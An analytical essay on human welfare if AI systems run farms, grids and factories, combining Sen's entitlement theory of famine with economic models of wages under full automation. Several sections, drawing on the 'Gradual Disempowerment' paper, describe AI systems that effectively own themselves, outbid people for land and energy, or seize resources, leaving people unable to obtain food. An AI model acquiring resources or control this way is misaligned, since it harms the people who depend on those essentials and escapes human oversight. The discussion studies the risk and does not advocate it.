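# Human welfare when AI systems control the production of essentials

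## Background: famine, entitlement and control of production

Essentials are the goods people die without: food, water, energy, heat, basic medicine, and the inputs needed to produce them. Most households get them through somebody's work, either on their own land or for a wage. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to run farms, power grids and factories with little human help, households might no longer be able to get essentials through work, and those systems, or the few people who owned them, would control what everybody else needs to stay alive. Economists and AI researchers have asked what would follow, focusing mostly on falling wages, political neglect or lost bargaining power. Scholars of famine have spent decades studying why people starve when there is food nearby, but little published work connects their research to the question about AI.

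A country could harvest more grain and generate more electricity than ever while hardly any firm had a reason to hire a person, because machines did nearly all the work, from sowing seed to balancing the power supply. The warehouses would be full, but whether the people who used to do the work still ate would depend on the person or system that decided who got the goods.

### What counts as a famine

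The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a joint scheme of governments, UN agencies and aid organisations, grades hunger on a five-step scale. IPC (2024) uses the word "famine" only for an area that meets three thresholds together: at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from the combination of malnutrition and disease. In a town of 100,000, the death threshold means 20 deaths a day, which over a year would come to about 7 percent of the town.

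According to PBS's *Experts warned that Gaza was at risk of famine*, field teams assessing famine can measure the circumference of a child's upper arm instead of weight and height, with a threshold of 15 percent. They can also use a threshold of four daily deaths per 10,000 children under five instead of two per 10,000 people. FEWS NET (2025), the famine early warning network, used the arm measure in Gaza, where screenings of more than 15,000 young children found malnutrition rates between 12.7 and 19.9 percent. Analysts who have clear evidence for only two of the three thresholds may classify a famine if they reasonably judge that the area has probably reached the third.

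The IPC also classifies households separately from areas. A household with almost no food left and no way of getting more is in "Catastrophe", even if too few of its neighbours are in the same state for the area to be in famine. In a rich, automated country, the people who lost their incomes might live scattered among people who eat well, so many households could starve without any district meeting the threshold for famine. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* reports a related criticism, made in *The Lancet*, that the IPC designed its death threshold for rural African settings and that mass starvation in middle-income cities can go unclassified for a long time.

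Famine still occurs. The European Commission's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) reports that 266 million people in 47 countries and territories faced high acute food insecurity in 2025, mainly because of conflict, and that there was famine in Gaza and parts of Sudan. In September 2026 the IPC's *Somalia* alert warned of a risk of famine among displaced people in Baidoa. Over the long term, however, famine deaths have fallen. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) estimates that about 128 million people died in famines between the 1860s and 2016, very few of them in the last four decades of that period.

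### How people get food, and how they lose it

The older explanation of famine is food availability decline, a fall in a region's total food supply, caused for example by drought. The economist Amartya Sen thought this a poor guide. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) distinguished starvation, which means that some people do not have enough to eat, from a shortage of food. A shortage can cause starvation, but so can other things, so the cause has to be investigated in each case.

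In Sen's alternative, a person starts with an endowment of land, tools, savings and, above all, the ability to work. Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, also includes less tangible things, such as skill or citizenship of a state that pays benefits. The person then turns the endowment into goods at the current rates, such as the yield of a field, the wage for a day's work, the price of bread or the level of a pension. Sen calls this set of rates the "exchange entitlement mapping". The person's entitlement is every combination of goods they could legally obtain in this way. If no combination contains enough food to live on, the person suffers an entitlement failure, and when many people in one community suffer it at the same time, there is a famine. By these definitions, an entitlement failure can happen only because the endowment shrinks or the rates get worse.

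Sen used "entitlement" to describe what the law lets a person have, though the word misleads many readers because it sounds like a moral right. Someone owns a loaf because they paid for it, owned the money because they sold an umbrella, and owned the umbrella because they made it from bamboo grown on land their father left them. Famine deaths "can reflect legality with a vengeance", as Sen put it in his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, because equally lawful steps can leave another person with nothing.

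People get food in four main ways, and each has its own weak points.

People who grow their own food can lose access to it if they lose their land, if drought destroys the crop, or if seed and fertiliser cost more than the harvest is worth.

People who work for their food can lose access to it if they fall ill, lose their job or their wage falls. Sen gives the example of a cyclone that destroys part of every crop. Share-croppers, who keep a portion of what they grow, all get somewhat less, while landowners dismiss some of their hired labourers, who then have no income.

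People who buy their food can go hungry because its price rises or because the price of whatever they sell falls. Herders and fishermen often survive by selling meat or fish and buying grain, which provides cheaper calories. A fisherman can therefore starve when the price of fish slumps, even if his boat and catch are as good as ever.

People who rely on state benefits for food can lose access to it if the state cuts those benefits or lets inflation reduce their value. Osmani counts a pension that the law obliges the state to pay as part of a person's entitlement, but excludes charity because the giver may stop at any time and the recipient has no claim to it.

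Most people in a market economy depend on two of these at once, because they sell their work for money and then buy food with it. This makes them more vulnerable than their standard of living suggests. Sen argued that rich countries avoid famine because they have social security, not because their average income is high. He argued that with unemployment as high as it was in Britain and America around 1980, many people would have starved without benefits. In his lecture, Sen quotes Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* on a country where the demand for labour shrinks every year. Workers from the better trades crowd into the lowest ones, wages there fall to bare subsistence, some people still find no work, and "want, famine, and mortality" spread from the lowest class to those above it. Smith was writing about a country in economic decline, but the mechanism requires only a falling demand for labour,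 which could happen while output grew.

The older view that food shortages cause famine holds up better than its critics sometimes suppose. Sen (1981), in *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, held that famines often occur without any significant fall in food supply per head, most famously in Bengal in 1943. But as Osmani rightly insists, Sen never denied that crop failure can cause famine. A bad harvest starves people by wrecking their entitlements, since the farmer has no crop, the farmhand has no work and the townsman faces a higher price. Sen objected to looking only at a region's total food supply. The total cannot explain a famine in which supply held steady, and even when supply did fall, it cannot explain why some groups died while others ate normally. On Sen's account, relying on the total also leads to deaths, because officials who see food output keeping up with population feel free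 to do nothing.

### Three households

An invented village shows how the routes to food differ. Three households each need 60 kilograms of grain a month to survive, and grain costs one coin a kilogram. Each month, a labourer earns 100 coins, a smallholder's plot yields the equivalent of 90 kilograms of grain, and a pensioner receives 80 coins from the state. None of them has savings, credit or anything they could sell quickly.

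| Grain each household can command in a month | Normal times | Grain price doubles | Wages halve | Local harvest halves, traders bring in grain at the old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labourer | 100 kg | 50 kg: starves | 50 kg: starves | 100 kg |
| Smallholder | 90 kg | 90 kg | 90 kg | 45 kg: starves |
| Pensioner | 80 kg | 40 kg: starves | 80 kg | 80 kg |

At least one household starves in every column after the first, though the country may have as much grain as before in all of them. The price might double, for instance, because people in the towns have grown richer and are buying more, which is one of the causes Sen lists. The smallholder then gains, with 30 spare kilograms to sell at twice the price. The total falls only if the harvest fails *and* no grain comes in from outside. If the price doubles as a result, the three households command 50, 45 and 40 kilograms, and all of them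 starve.

To derive the table's results, let *p* be the price of grain and *r* the amount a household needs. A household that lives on a money income *m* survives if *m*/*p* is at least *r*, while one that lives on its own harvest *q* survives if *q* is at least *r*, whatever the price. The subsistence wage, the lowest wage that buys enough to stay alive, is therefore *p* × *r*, or 60 coins in normal times. When the price doubles, it rises to 120 coins, and the labourer's 100 coins, which were more than enough a month earlier, no longer buy enough grain.

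Small changes in how people are paid can change who survives. A labourer paid in grain is not harmed when the price of grain doubles. A pensioner whose pension rises with the grain price is also protected, for as long as the state pays it.

Suppose machines compete for the labourer's job and halve the wage to 50 coins, but also make grain cheaper to grow. If the price falls to 0.80 coins, the wage buys 62.5 kilograms and the household survives. If it falls only to 0.90, the wage buys about 56 kilograms and the household starves, even though grain is cheaper than before. The household's survival therefore depends on how far prices fall relative to wages. If the wage falls to zero, the labourer can't buy grain at any positive price and needs land, a share in the machines, or a transfer from someone who owns land or machines.

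### Owner, delegated and autonomous control

Much depends, for the smallholder and the pensioner, on who controls production. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human needs partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. They note that payments to labour have made up around 60 percent of US national output for over a century, so a great deal of income is at stake. In their most extreme scenario, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. They also distinguish a world in which a small group of humans holds power from one in which power has in effect passed to AI systems. Splitting the second possibility in two gives three kinds of control. The matching below between kinds of control and kinds of entitlement is an inference from reading Sen and Kulveit and colleagues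 together, and does not appear in either source.

Under *owner control*, AI systems run production, and human owners or states decide who receives the output. Entitlements from labour are most at risk, since the owners have little need for workers. People without land or shares then live on transfers, and their security depends on whether those transfers are legal claims, like the pension in the village, or gifts. A court can enforce a legal claim only if somebody still has the power to make the owners obey the court.

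Under *delegated control*, humans still own production, but AI systems make the decisions and people can no longer easily check or replace them. Kulveit and colleagues think competition pushes firms this way, because a company that insists on close human oversight loses to one that does not, and because AI may work too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to follow. This threatens people's ability to buy essentials or be given them. Endowments and laws can look untouched while automated systems set prices, grant credit and judge who qualifies for relief. In his lecture, Sen distinguishes a "pull" failure, in which a person lacks the means to pay, from a "response" failure, in which the person can pay but the food does not come. A labourer without a wage suffers a pull failure. If routing software stops supplying a town, a pensioner there with money in the bank suffers a response failure,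 which more money would not fix.

Under *autonomous control*, AI systems hold resources themselves and use them for their own goals. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some systems may "effectively own themselves", and that AI systems may outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. People could then lose their endowments, including the smallholder's land, whereas in the village only a failed harvest could hurt the smallholder. Sen's analysis still applies if AI systems buy the land and water. But entitlement covers only what people can get by lawful means, and Sen listed the neglect of looting among the limitations of his approach. If AI systems seize the resources, prices and wages will explain little of the harm, which would be closer to conquest than to market failure.

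Real arrangements would probably be mixed, and one could turn into another without anyone deciding it should. For example, an owner who stops reading the reports has moved some way from owner control towards delegated control.

### Four views and where they part

Writers on the subject hold four main views. Some expect markets and ownership to keep people fed, because automation will make essentials so cheap that a little work, some savings or a few shares will buy enough. Others expect AI-driven demand for land and energy, together with falling wages, to price people out of food even when it is plentiful. A third group expects those in control, whether owners or governments, to neglect people whose work and taxes they no longer need. A fourth group thinks people's safety depends either on leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm its interests,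 or on the AI's own concern for people, and therefore on alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts on what people want.

Much of the disagreement is over questions with a historical record. Have people starved while food was available, and if so, what kept them from getting it? Have rulers who controlled the food fed people who could not remove them from power? Does controlling a supply of food or fuel give power over the people who depend on it, or do they find other suppliers? Could people go back to feeding themselves if the AI systems stopped, or stopped serving them?

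Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past relied on human beings to keep them going, which left people with some influence over them. The historical record therefore includes no ruler who could do without people altogether. This gap matters most for the question of whether the safeguards that have prevented famine, from relief works to elections and a free press, would still work if those in control no longer needed the people those safeguards protect.

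## The view that markets and ownership will keep people fed

In the village, whether a household survived depended on its income relative to the price of grain. The most hopeful of the four views starts from the same comparison.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict in *Life after work* that full automation will bring "sharply rising standards of living", even though they expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence. They argue that wages are only one source of income and that the other sources will grow enormously. They write for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

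### Cheap essentials

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to free adults from the need to work, as farm machinery freed children. On traditional farms, children as young as five worked because their families could not afford to let them play. Reapers, steel ploughs and combine harvesters increased the food produced per hour of work, and families that no longer depended on a child's earnings stopped sending the child to work.

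The precedent supports about half of this. Machines made food cheap relative to incomes, but the children who stopped working depended on their parents' earnings for food. Their history therefore doesn't show what would happen to a household in which nobody's work is worth paying for.

Automating labour can't bring the price of food below the cost of the land, energy, water and materials needed to produce it. Suppose that 60 percent of the village's normal grain price, one coin a kilogram, pays for human work from field to shop, and the rest pays for those other inputs. If machines did all the work for almost nothing, the price would drop to about 0.40 coins and the subsistence wage from 60 coins to 24. A labourer who used to earn 100 coins could lose three-quarters of that and still afford to eat. If the other costs doubled, grain would cost 0.80 coins, the subsistence wage would be 48,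 and the same labourer could lose only about half. AI might well lower those costs too, through better crops or cheaper power.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks that people could keep earning an income from work. He grants that AI may one day do every task better than any human. His argument rests on comparative advantage, which means being better at one task relative to the other tasks one could do. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even someone who is worse than the machines at everything.

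Take a town that wants two things, grain and care visits to the sick. The numbers here are invented.

| One hour of work by | Grain it can produce | Or care visits it can make | Grain given up for each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 kg | 10 | 100 kg |
| A person | 2 kg | 1 | 2 kg |

AI is 500 times better than people at farming and ten times better at care. Suppose the town has 10 hours of AI time a day, 100 hours of human time, and wants 100 visits. Making the visits would take all of AI's time, but if people make them, AI can produce 10,000 kilograms of grain instead. Each hour of human care therefore frees AI to produce 100 kilograms of grain, so an owner of AI gains by hiring a carer at any hourly wage worth less than that, even though the carer is slower than AI.

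This argument depends entirely on AI time being scarce. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, because AI needs computing power that people do not, and the world has a limited amount of it at any moment. In Smith's example, a unit of computing yields $1,000 of value as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor yields $200. Using the computing for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human works as the doctor.

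Readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so it gives up more and more by diverting AI to a lesser task. The example of the town partly supports this. If AI becomes twice as good at farming, leaving ten care visits to people frees it to grow 2,000 kilograms of grain, and the most an owner would pay a carer doubles to 200 kilograms an hour. But if AI becomes a hundred times better at care and no better at farming, that maximum falls to one kilogram an hour. The carer would then do better growing grain by hand at two kilograms an hour, which is enough to live on but requires a field.

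Even with the original numbers, 100 kilograms is the most a carer could earn. If carers offer more visits than the town wants, they will bid the wage down towards the two kilograms they could grow for themselves. People without land can't grow even that, so their wage could fall further. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues more generally that some human work can stay valuable while wages collapse, jobs disappear and most of the gains go to owners of capital. That seems right, because comparative advantage determines who should do which job, not whether the job pays enough to buy food.

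Smith also names an exception, which is the important one for survival. People don't need computing, but they and AI both need energy. If an owner can get more computing just by buying more energy, the scarcity of AI time no longer protects people. Suppose the energy that keeps a carer fed, warm and working for an hour could instead supply a fifth of an hour of AI time. That AI time is worth 200 kilograms of grain, while the carer earns at most 100, so the owner can outbid the carer for food and heat. The break-even point is a tenth of an hour of AI time, where the same energy yields one visit either way. If the energy could supply more AI time than that, in Smith's words, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings".

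Smith doubts that this will happen, for two reasons. First, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, by a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, while energy prices have changed little over time, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of computing. People don't need those other inputs to feed themselves, so they don't have to compete with AI for them. Second, Smith expects most governments to step in if lives are at stake. The first reason depends on how people make chips today. It would weaken if AI designed and built chip factories cheaply, and people would then lose this protection just as AI became most capable.

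Smith separately worries about adjustment. In Smith's example, AI takes over the job of doctor, and the job returns to people ten years later, after medical schools have declined. Even if an economy is moving toward a comfortable equilibrium, households with no savings can go without food for a month during the adjustment.

### When wages fall and when they rise

People who forecast collapsing wages, such as Barnett, usually model AI as a vast number of extra workers. Some optimists instead count it as capital, like the power loom, and point out that adding capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. They expect AI to take over jobs piecemeal, with people moving up to direct it. Programmers would lead teams of programs, and writers would edit the work of artificial reporters. Once AI can manage too, these optimists expect people to act like a company's board of directors and decide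 what the economy is for. But a board acts for shareholders, and people who own no shares have no seat on it, so people's welfare would again depend on ownership rather than wages.

The economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, defines full automation as machines being able to make everything people like to consume for less than the human labour in it costs now. In nearly every economic model, total output then rises greatly and labour's share of it falls greatly. Wages are the product of the two, so they could rise or fall.

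The outcome depends on whether people still add something that machines lack, and on whether doubling both machines and labour doubles output. Output may rise by less because land and other natural resources have not doubled. The table applies three of Trammell's formulas to a single worker, where *Y* is output, *K* is the quantity of machines, *L* is labour, and the wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output. Values can be meaningfully compared only along a row.

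| Assumption | Formula | Wage when *K* = 100 | Wage when *K* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still add something of their own | *Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)² | 11 | 101 |
| Machines are perfect substitutes for people | *Y* = *K* + *L* | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect substitutes, and natural resources run short | *Y* = √(*K* + *L*) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In the top row, the worker's share of output falls from 9 percent to 1 percent, but the wage rises ninefold. In the middle row, a robot can do the same job for the price of electricity, but the wage stays the same because the electricity now produces something valuable and its price reflects that value. Wages collapse only in the bottom row, where each extra machine leaves less land and fewer resources for every worker, human or machine.

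Trammell warns economists who find this reassuring that wages can fall towards zero even with no shortage of land. If technology improves faster for machines that work alone than for machines that help people, owners move their capital to the machines that work alone, and workers are left with only the most necessary tools.

Some evidence suggests that today's economies are still in the range where automation raises wages. *Resolving the automation paradox (2026)*, an MIT working paper, estimates that labour's share of income is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages there. It also estimates that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the same model, wages begin to fall once labour's share drops below the wage-maximising level, so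 the finding is much weaker evidence about wages near full automation than about wages in the next stage.

Trammell treats natural resources as a minor drag for now, because only a small share of output is spent on them, but limits this claim to economies not too far from today's. Food and heat depend more on land and energy than most goods do, so the economy-wide average wage could hold up while buying less grain.

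### Living on what people own

Replying to a reader, Trammell guessed that most income will eventually come from investments or redistribution, whatever happens to wages. Barnett and colleagues agree, and argue that even small holdings will probably be enough for a comfortable retirement, because full automation will make the world so much richer. They compare humanity to the citizens of Qatar, who live well in a country where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce. (The migrants, who do the work, are not eligible for most of the benefits. The comparison is comforting only to people who are sure of being counted as citizens.)

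In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argues that people should worry about whether much more capable AI systems will respect their property, rather than whether the systems will share human values. He compares humanity's position to that of a person choosing a country to retire to. Retirees look for people they know and like, low prices, and protection against theft and violence; they don't study the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values. Hanson argues that once AI systems far surpass people, humanity will likewise have few skills to sell and will need the systems to respect its property. If they do, he expects human "retirement income" to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

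The key condition is that AI systems use the same law with people as among themselves. Hanson argues in *Chalmers Reply #2* that they might. If courts routinely enforce contracts for retirement and inheritance, later generations will hesitate to break them, because a breach could unravel the other contracts their own society depends on. He adds in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that law already keeps the peace between people, even though some are many times more powerful than others.

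*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that a powerful agent gains by taking a person's property if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. Its author initially expected law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they are, but came partly round to Hanson's view. In Hanson's argument, the cost of theft includes the fear that the legal order would unravel. The size of that cost depends on whether AI systems see people as parties to the same legal order as themselves. Settlers have often honoured contracts with one another while taking land from people they placed outside the law.

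The argument has a gap even if nobody steals anything. In Sen's terms, Hanson's law protects people's endowments (what they own) but not the exchange rates (what their endowments can buy). The pensioner in the village received all 80 coins on time and still starved when the price of grain doubled. A retiree with bonds and no land is in the same position, whereas one who owns a field or a power station gains from the price rise.

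### Who owns capital and land now

Most people own very little. The richest tenth of adults hold three-quarters of the world's wealth, and the poorest half, 2.8 billion adults, hold 2 percent, according to World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of its 2026 report. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts average wealth in the poorest half at about €6,500, or $7,550. At an assumed return of 5 percent a year, that would yield roughly $380 a year, or about a dollar a day. This is about a third of the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day in consumption, cited in Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*, though the comparison is rough because the Bank adjusts its line for local prices.

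UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) sorts the adults of 56 markets into bands. The last column applies the same 5 percent.

| Wealth per adult | Adults | Share of adults | Yearly income at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 1.62 billion | 42.1% | Under $500 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 1.58 billion | 41.1% | $500 to $5,000 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 588 million | 15.3% | $5,000 to $50,000 |
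| Over $1 million | 58 million | 1.5% | Over $50,000 |

At today's values, about one adult in six in the sample could draw at least $5,000 a year from capital. The worldwide share is lower, because the sample's 56 markets hold over 92 percent of global wealth and leave out about 1.7 billion adults.

Barnett and colleagues would answer that today's values don't matter because output will grow, and they call a tenfold rise a very conservative guess. Adults in the lowest band own about $2,000 each on average. If every holding grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, they would have $20,000. At a 5% return, that would bring in $1,000 a year, still a little under $3 a day, which would also have to feed any children. The argument would work if returns were much higher or food much cheaper, and both are possible. But the holdings also have to grow with the economy. Shares in the companies that own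 the machines might do so, but cash, cattle or a house in a town that has lost its employers might not.

Few poor people own such shares, even in the United States, the country with the most wealth. The Motley Fool cites a Gallup survey of April 2026 in which 58 percent of US adults owned some stock, and a Federal Reserve survey in which 61 percent had a retirement savings account. Yet the poorer half of households held only 1.1 percent of stocks and mutual fund shares, according to the Federal Reserve series *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (FRED, 2026). UBS puts average wealth per US adult at $696,277 and the median at $68,998. With a 5 percent annual return on that wealth, the median adult would receive about $3,450 a year.

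These totals include land and houses, which matter more in poorer countries. Financial assets make up 79 percent of gross wealth in the United States and 26 percent in India. A small plot may be worth far less than a share portfolio, but its owner can eat the crop whatever the market does. The plot gives little protection if the owner has to sell it to pay a debt or a tax.

The evidence that ownership is spreading is mixed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What the world learned from the American century* that the share of adults with less than $10,000 in wealth has fallen from nearly 75 percent in 2000 to just over 40 percent. UBS's chief economist attributes part of that drop to inflation, and median wealth fell in 2025 in most of the 56 markets UBS studied. According to the World Inequality Lab, the poorest half's wealth has grown by about 3.4 percent a year over three decades, slightly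 faster than the richest tenth's, while billionaires' wealth has grown by 8 percent a year. The gap could widen further after full automation. Trammell argues in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* that inheritance would then become far more important, and that the best returns are already moving into private companies, which concentrates wealth.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people who start with negligible capital may "perhaps even starve". They think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, where they expect public funds to support people who lack capital. The poorest half of the world's adults numbers 2.8 billion, and most of them live outside those countries.

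### What the view has to assume

The view holds only if property is secure, ownership is broad, and land and energy stay affordable, all at the same time. If property is secure but few people own it, the law protects the owners' food even while others go hungry. Broad ownership does little good if inflation or a change in the law can take away what small holders have. Hanson notes a version of this danger with immigration, where newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the laws under which the natives prosper. AI systems that can vote, or influence those who do, could overturn such laws without breaking any contracts.

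Affordable land and energy matter most because the other arguments depend on them. Their cost limits how cheap food can get and determines whether Smith's carer can outbid a data centre, and a shortage of natural resources is what makes wages collapse in the bottom row of Trammell's table. Smith reposted the essay in 2026 with a new introduction arguing that the real economic danger is AI taking so much land and energy that too little remains for people. Smith now wants laws to limit how much data centres can use, so the best-known market argument for continued human prosperity depends on a government that is willing to restrain the market.

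## The view that people can be priced out of food amid plenty

In *Life after work*, Matthew Barnett expects living standards to rise. But in an early 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett argued that human wages could fall below subsistence level, and put the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett was not forecasting starvation, and hoped that people would live comfortably on investments, state benefits and charity instead.

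A household with no investments and no claim on the state has only its wages and charity, and charity doesn't count towards its entitlement. If its wages don't cover the price of its food, that is an entitlement failure, however much food is in the warehouses.

### More workers on the same land

Once AI can do any job, a firm can add workers by running more copies of a program, so the supply of labour can grow far faster than the supply of land or energy. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, describes how Barnett models this, and then disputes it. The model uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs, and counts each AI as extra labour. With land and energy written in as a third input, the formula is

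*Y* = *A* × *K*ᵃ × *L*ᵇ × *T*ᶜ, where a + b + c = 1.

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is machines and buildings, *L* is all labour, human and artificial, and *T* is land and energy. The wage, again what one more worker adds to output, is

*w* = b × *A* × (*K*/*L*)ᵃ × (*T*/*L*)ᶜ.

Pay depends on technology, machines per worker, and land and energy per worker. Adding many AI workers lowers both ratios. The number of machines per worker can recover, because having more workers makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them. Tabarrok thinks this would eventually restore wages if nothing else were scarce. But nobody can build more land, and the good sites may already be taken by the time investment catches up.

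Suppose labour and machines both grow a thousandfold while land and energy stay the same. If a tenth of all income goes to land and energy (c = 0.1), the wage halves. If three-tenths does, the wage falls to an eighth of its original level. Better technology can make up the loss, and Barnett accepts that AI might speed up innovation enough to do so for a time, but worries that innovation must eventually hit limits.

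Technology does less to make food affordable than this suggests. In the same formula, the rent on a unit of land is c × *Y*/*T*, so the amount of land that a wage can rent is (b/c) × (*T*/*L*). The technology term drops out because an improvement that doubles wages also doubles rents. With a thousand times as much labour, a day's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. Technology helps a hungry worker only if it gets more food out of each hectare or makes food without farmland.

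Tabarrok mainly objects that the model treats AI as a *perfect substitute* for people, which means AI must replace workers at the same rate in every job. An AI that replaces ten software engineers must also replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Economists find that even workers with and without degrees aren't perfect substitutes for each other. If AI is much better at some jobs than at others, more AI raises the amount each person can produce. Tabarrok concedes that pay could still fall if automation makes the things people produce so plentiful that their prices drop faster than output per person rises.

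### Pay at the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a ceiling on wages without assuming a single exchange rate between computing and human work. The amount of computing needed to do a person's work must be finite, but it can differ by any factor from one task to the next. People then move to the work that would use the most computing if a machine did it, and an employer will pay them at most what that computing costs. Suppose the village labourer needs 60 coins a month for food, and the computing that replicates a month of the labourer's work rents for 40. The labourer can then earn at most 40 coins a month, which is too little to buy enough food.

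Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. They may leave people some supplementary jobs, such as crafts or hospitality, but those pay even less than the wage ceiling, so nobody bothers to automate them. Restrepo lists feeding and sheltering people among the likely bottlenecks. This holds for an economy that needs its people, but an economy in which machines do the work and much of the buying might grow without feeding anyone.

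Labour's share of income goes to zero because computing power keeps growing while the total computing capacity of human brains does not. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers humanity might one day build. Ten billion brains would together perform at most 10²⁸ operations a second.

Even so, Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much in total. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce things. If production also needs land and energy, Restrepo writes, "the logic breaks down", because the people in the zone have to outbid those running the machines for both. Restrepo expects the damage to be small, partly because AI would help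 expand the supply of energy and usable land, and adds that wages and rents combined would rise in any case. A farmer who owns the farm can rely on that combined rise, but a tenant or a farmhand can't, because it could consist entirely of rent.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates how wages might change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. It ranks tasks by how much computing they require and assumes that machines automate the least demanding ones first. In a simulation where machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation lowers wages, which recover from about the ninth year, once investment has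 caught up and labour is scarce again. Even a temporary fall could therefore leave people who live on wages short of income for years.

Adding a fixed resource, such as land, minerals or sunlight, makes all of this worse. Wages can grow forever without a fixed resource if enough tasks always remain for people. But if a fixed resource earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years, even if automation proceeds at its historical pace. After 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than machines, and from then on a worker earns the same as a unit of machinery.

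The model doesn't determine how low that floor is. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of machinery replaces one worker in every task it can do. If replacing a worker took five units, the worker would earn five times as much. Their results are therefore better evidence about the direction of wages than about whether the floor lies below the cost of food. They also find that wages can grow explosively if AI automates research as well as production. They expect both forces to operate but leave it to others to model them together.

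In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues that for most of history land was the scarce input and workers were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution made labour the bottleneck, and AI may reverse that. On this account, the good wages of the past couple of centuries are historically unusual.

### What happened to the horses

Machines have already replaced horses as workers, and in 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the horse's decline as a warning of what technology might do to human workers.

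*Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how demand for horses survived centuries of innovations that seemed to threaten it. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times the load it could pull on a road, but cheaper transport led people to ship more, so demand held up. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one between 1830 and 1833, but the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled over the second half of the century because goods still had to get to and from the station. Horse numbers fell after an engine was developed that could do nearly all of a horse's jobs. By 1960 the United States had 85 percent fewer horses than at the peak. The change took decades, and as late as 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

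Cheaper feed did not stop tractors from replacing horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced demand for it. But a horse also needed a stable, a vet and a lot of the farmer's time, and tractors made none of those cheaper. Similarly, a person whose bread costs almost nothing still has to pay for heat and medicine.

Tabarrok gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses did. First, engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, whereas AI's lead over people varies from job to job. Second, people can use new tools, which horses couldn't. Third, people own the machines, so they will spend some of the gains on things other people make. This third reason depends on *which* people own the machines, as did the case for markets. Tabarrok also says the worst case for wages would be fairly expensive robots with human-like abilities,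 which would take many jobs but add little to growth.

The horse analogy also misleads in the other direction. Few of the displaced horses were killed at first. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected meat plants slaughtered 6 percent. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, which suggests that numbers fell largely because farmers bred fewer replacements. A human population can't shrink painlessly to match employers' needs. Horses also had no savings, votes or legal rights, so their history is a fair warning only for people who have no entitlement except through work. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that the remaining horses are mostly kept for people's entertainment. No economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any threshold.

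### Absolute disempowerment

The danger described so far comes through wages. A household that lives on savings or a pension is in danger if the things it buys become more expensive or disappear. Kulveit and colleagues call the extreme case "absolute disempowerment" and contrast it with a milder "relative" kind, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy.

They describe three ways it could happen. In the first, AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, as the data centre did when it bid against Smith's carer, and this raises the price of anything made from them. Other things might be nearly free. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people surrounded by cheap entertainment in virtual worlds but unable to afford some necessities.

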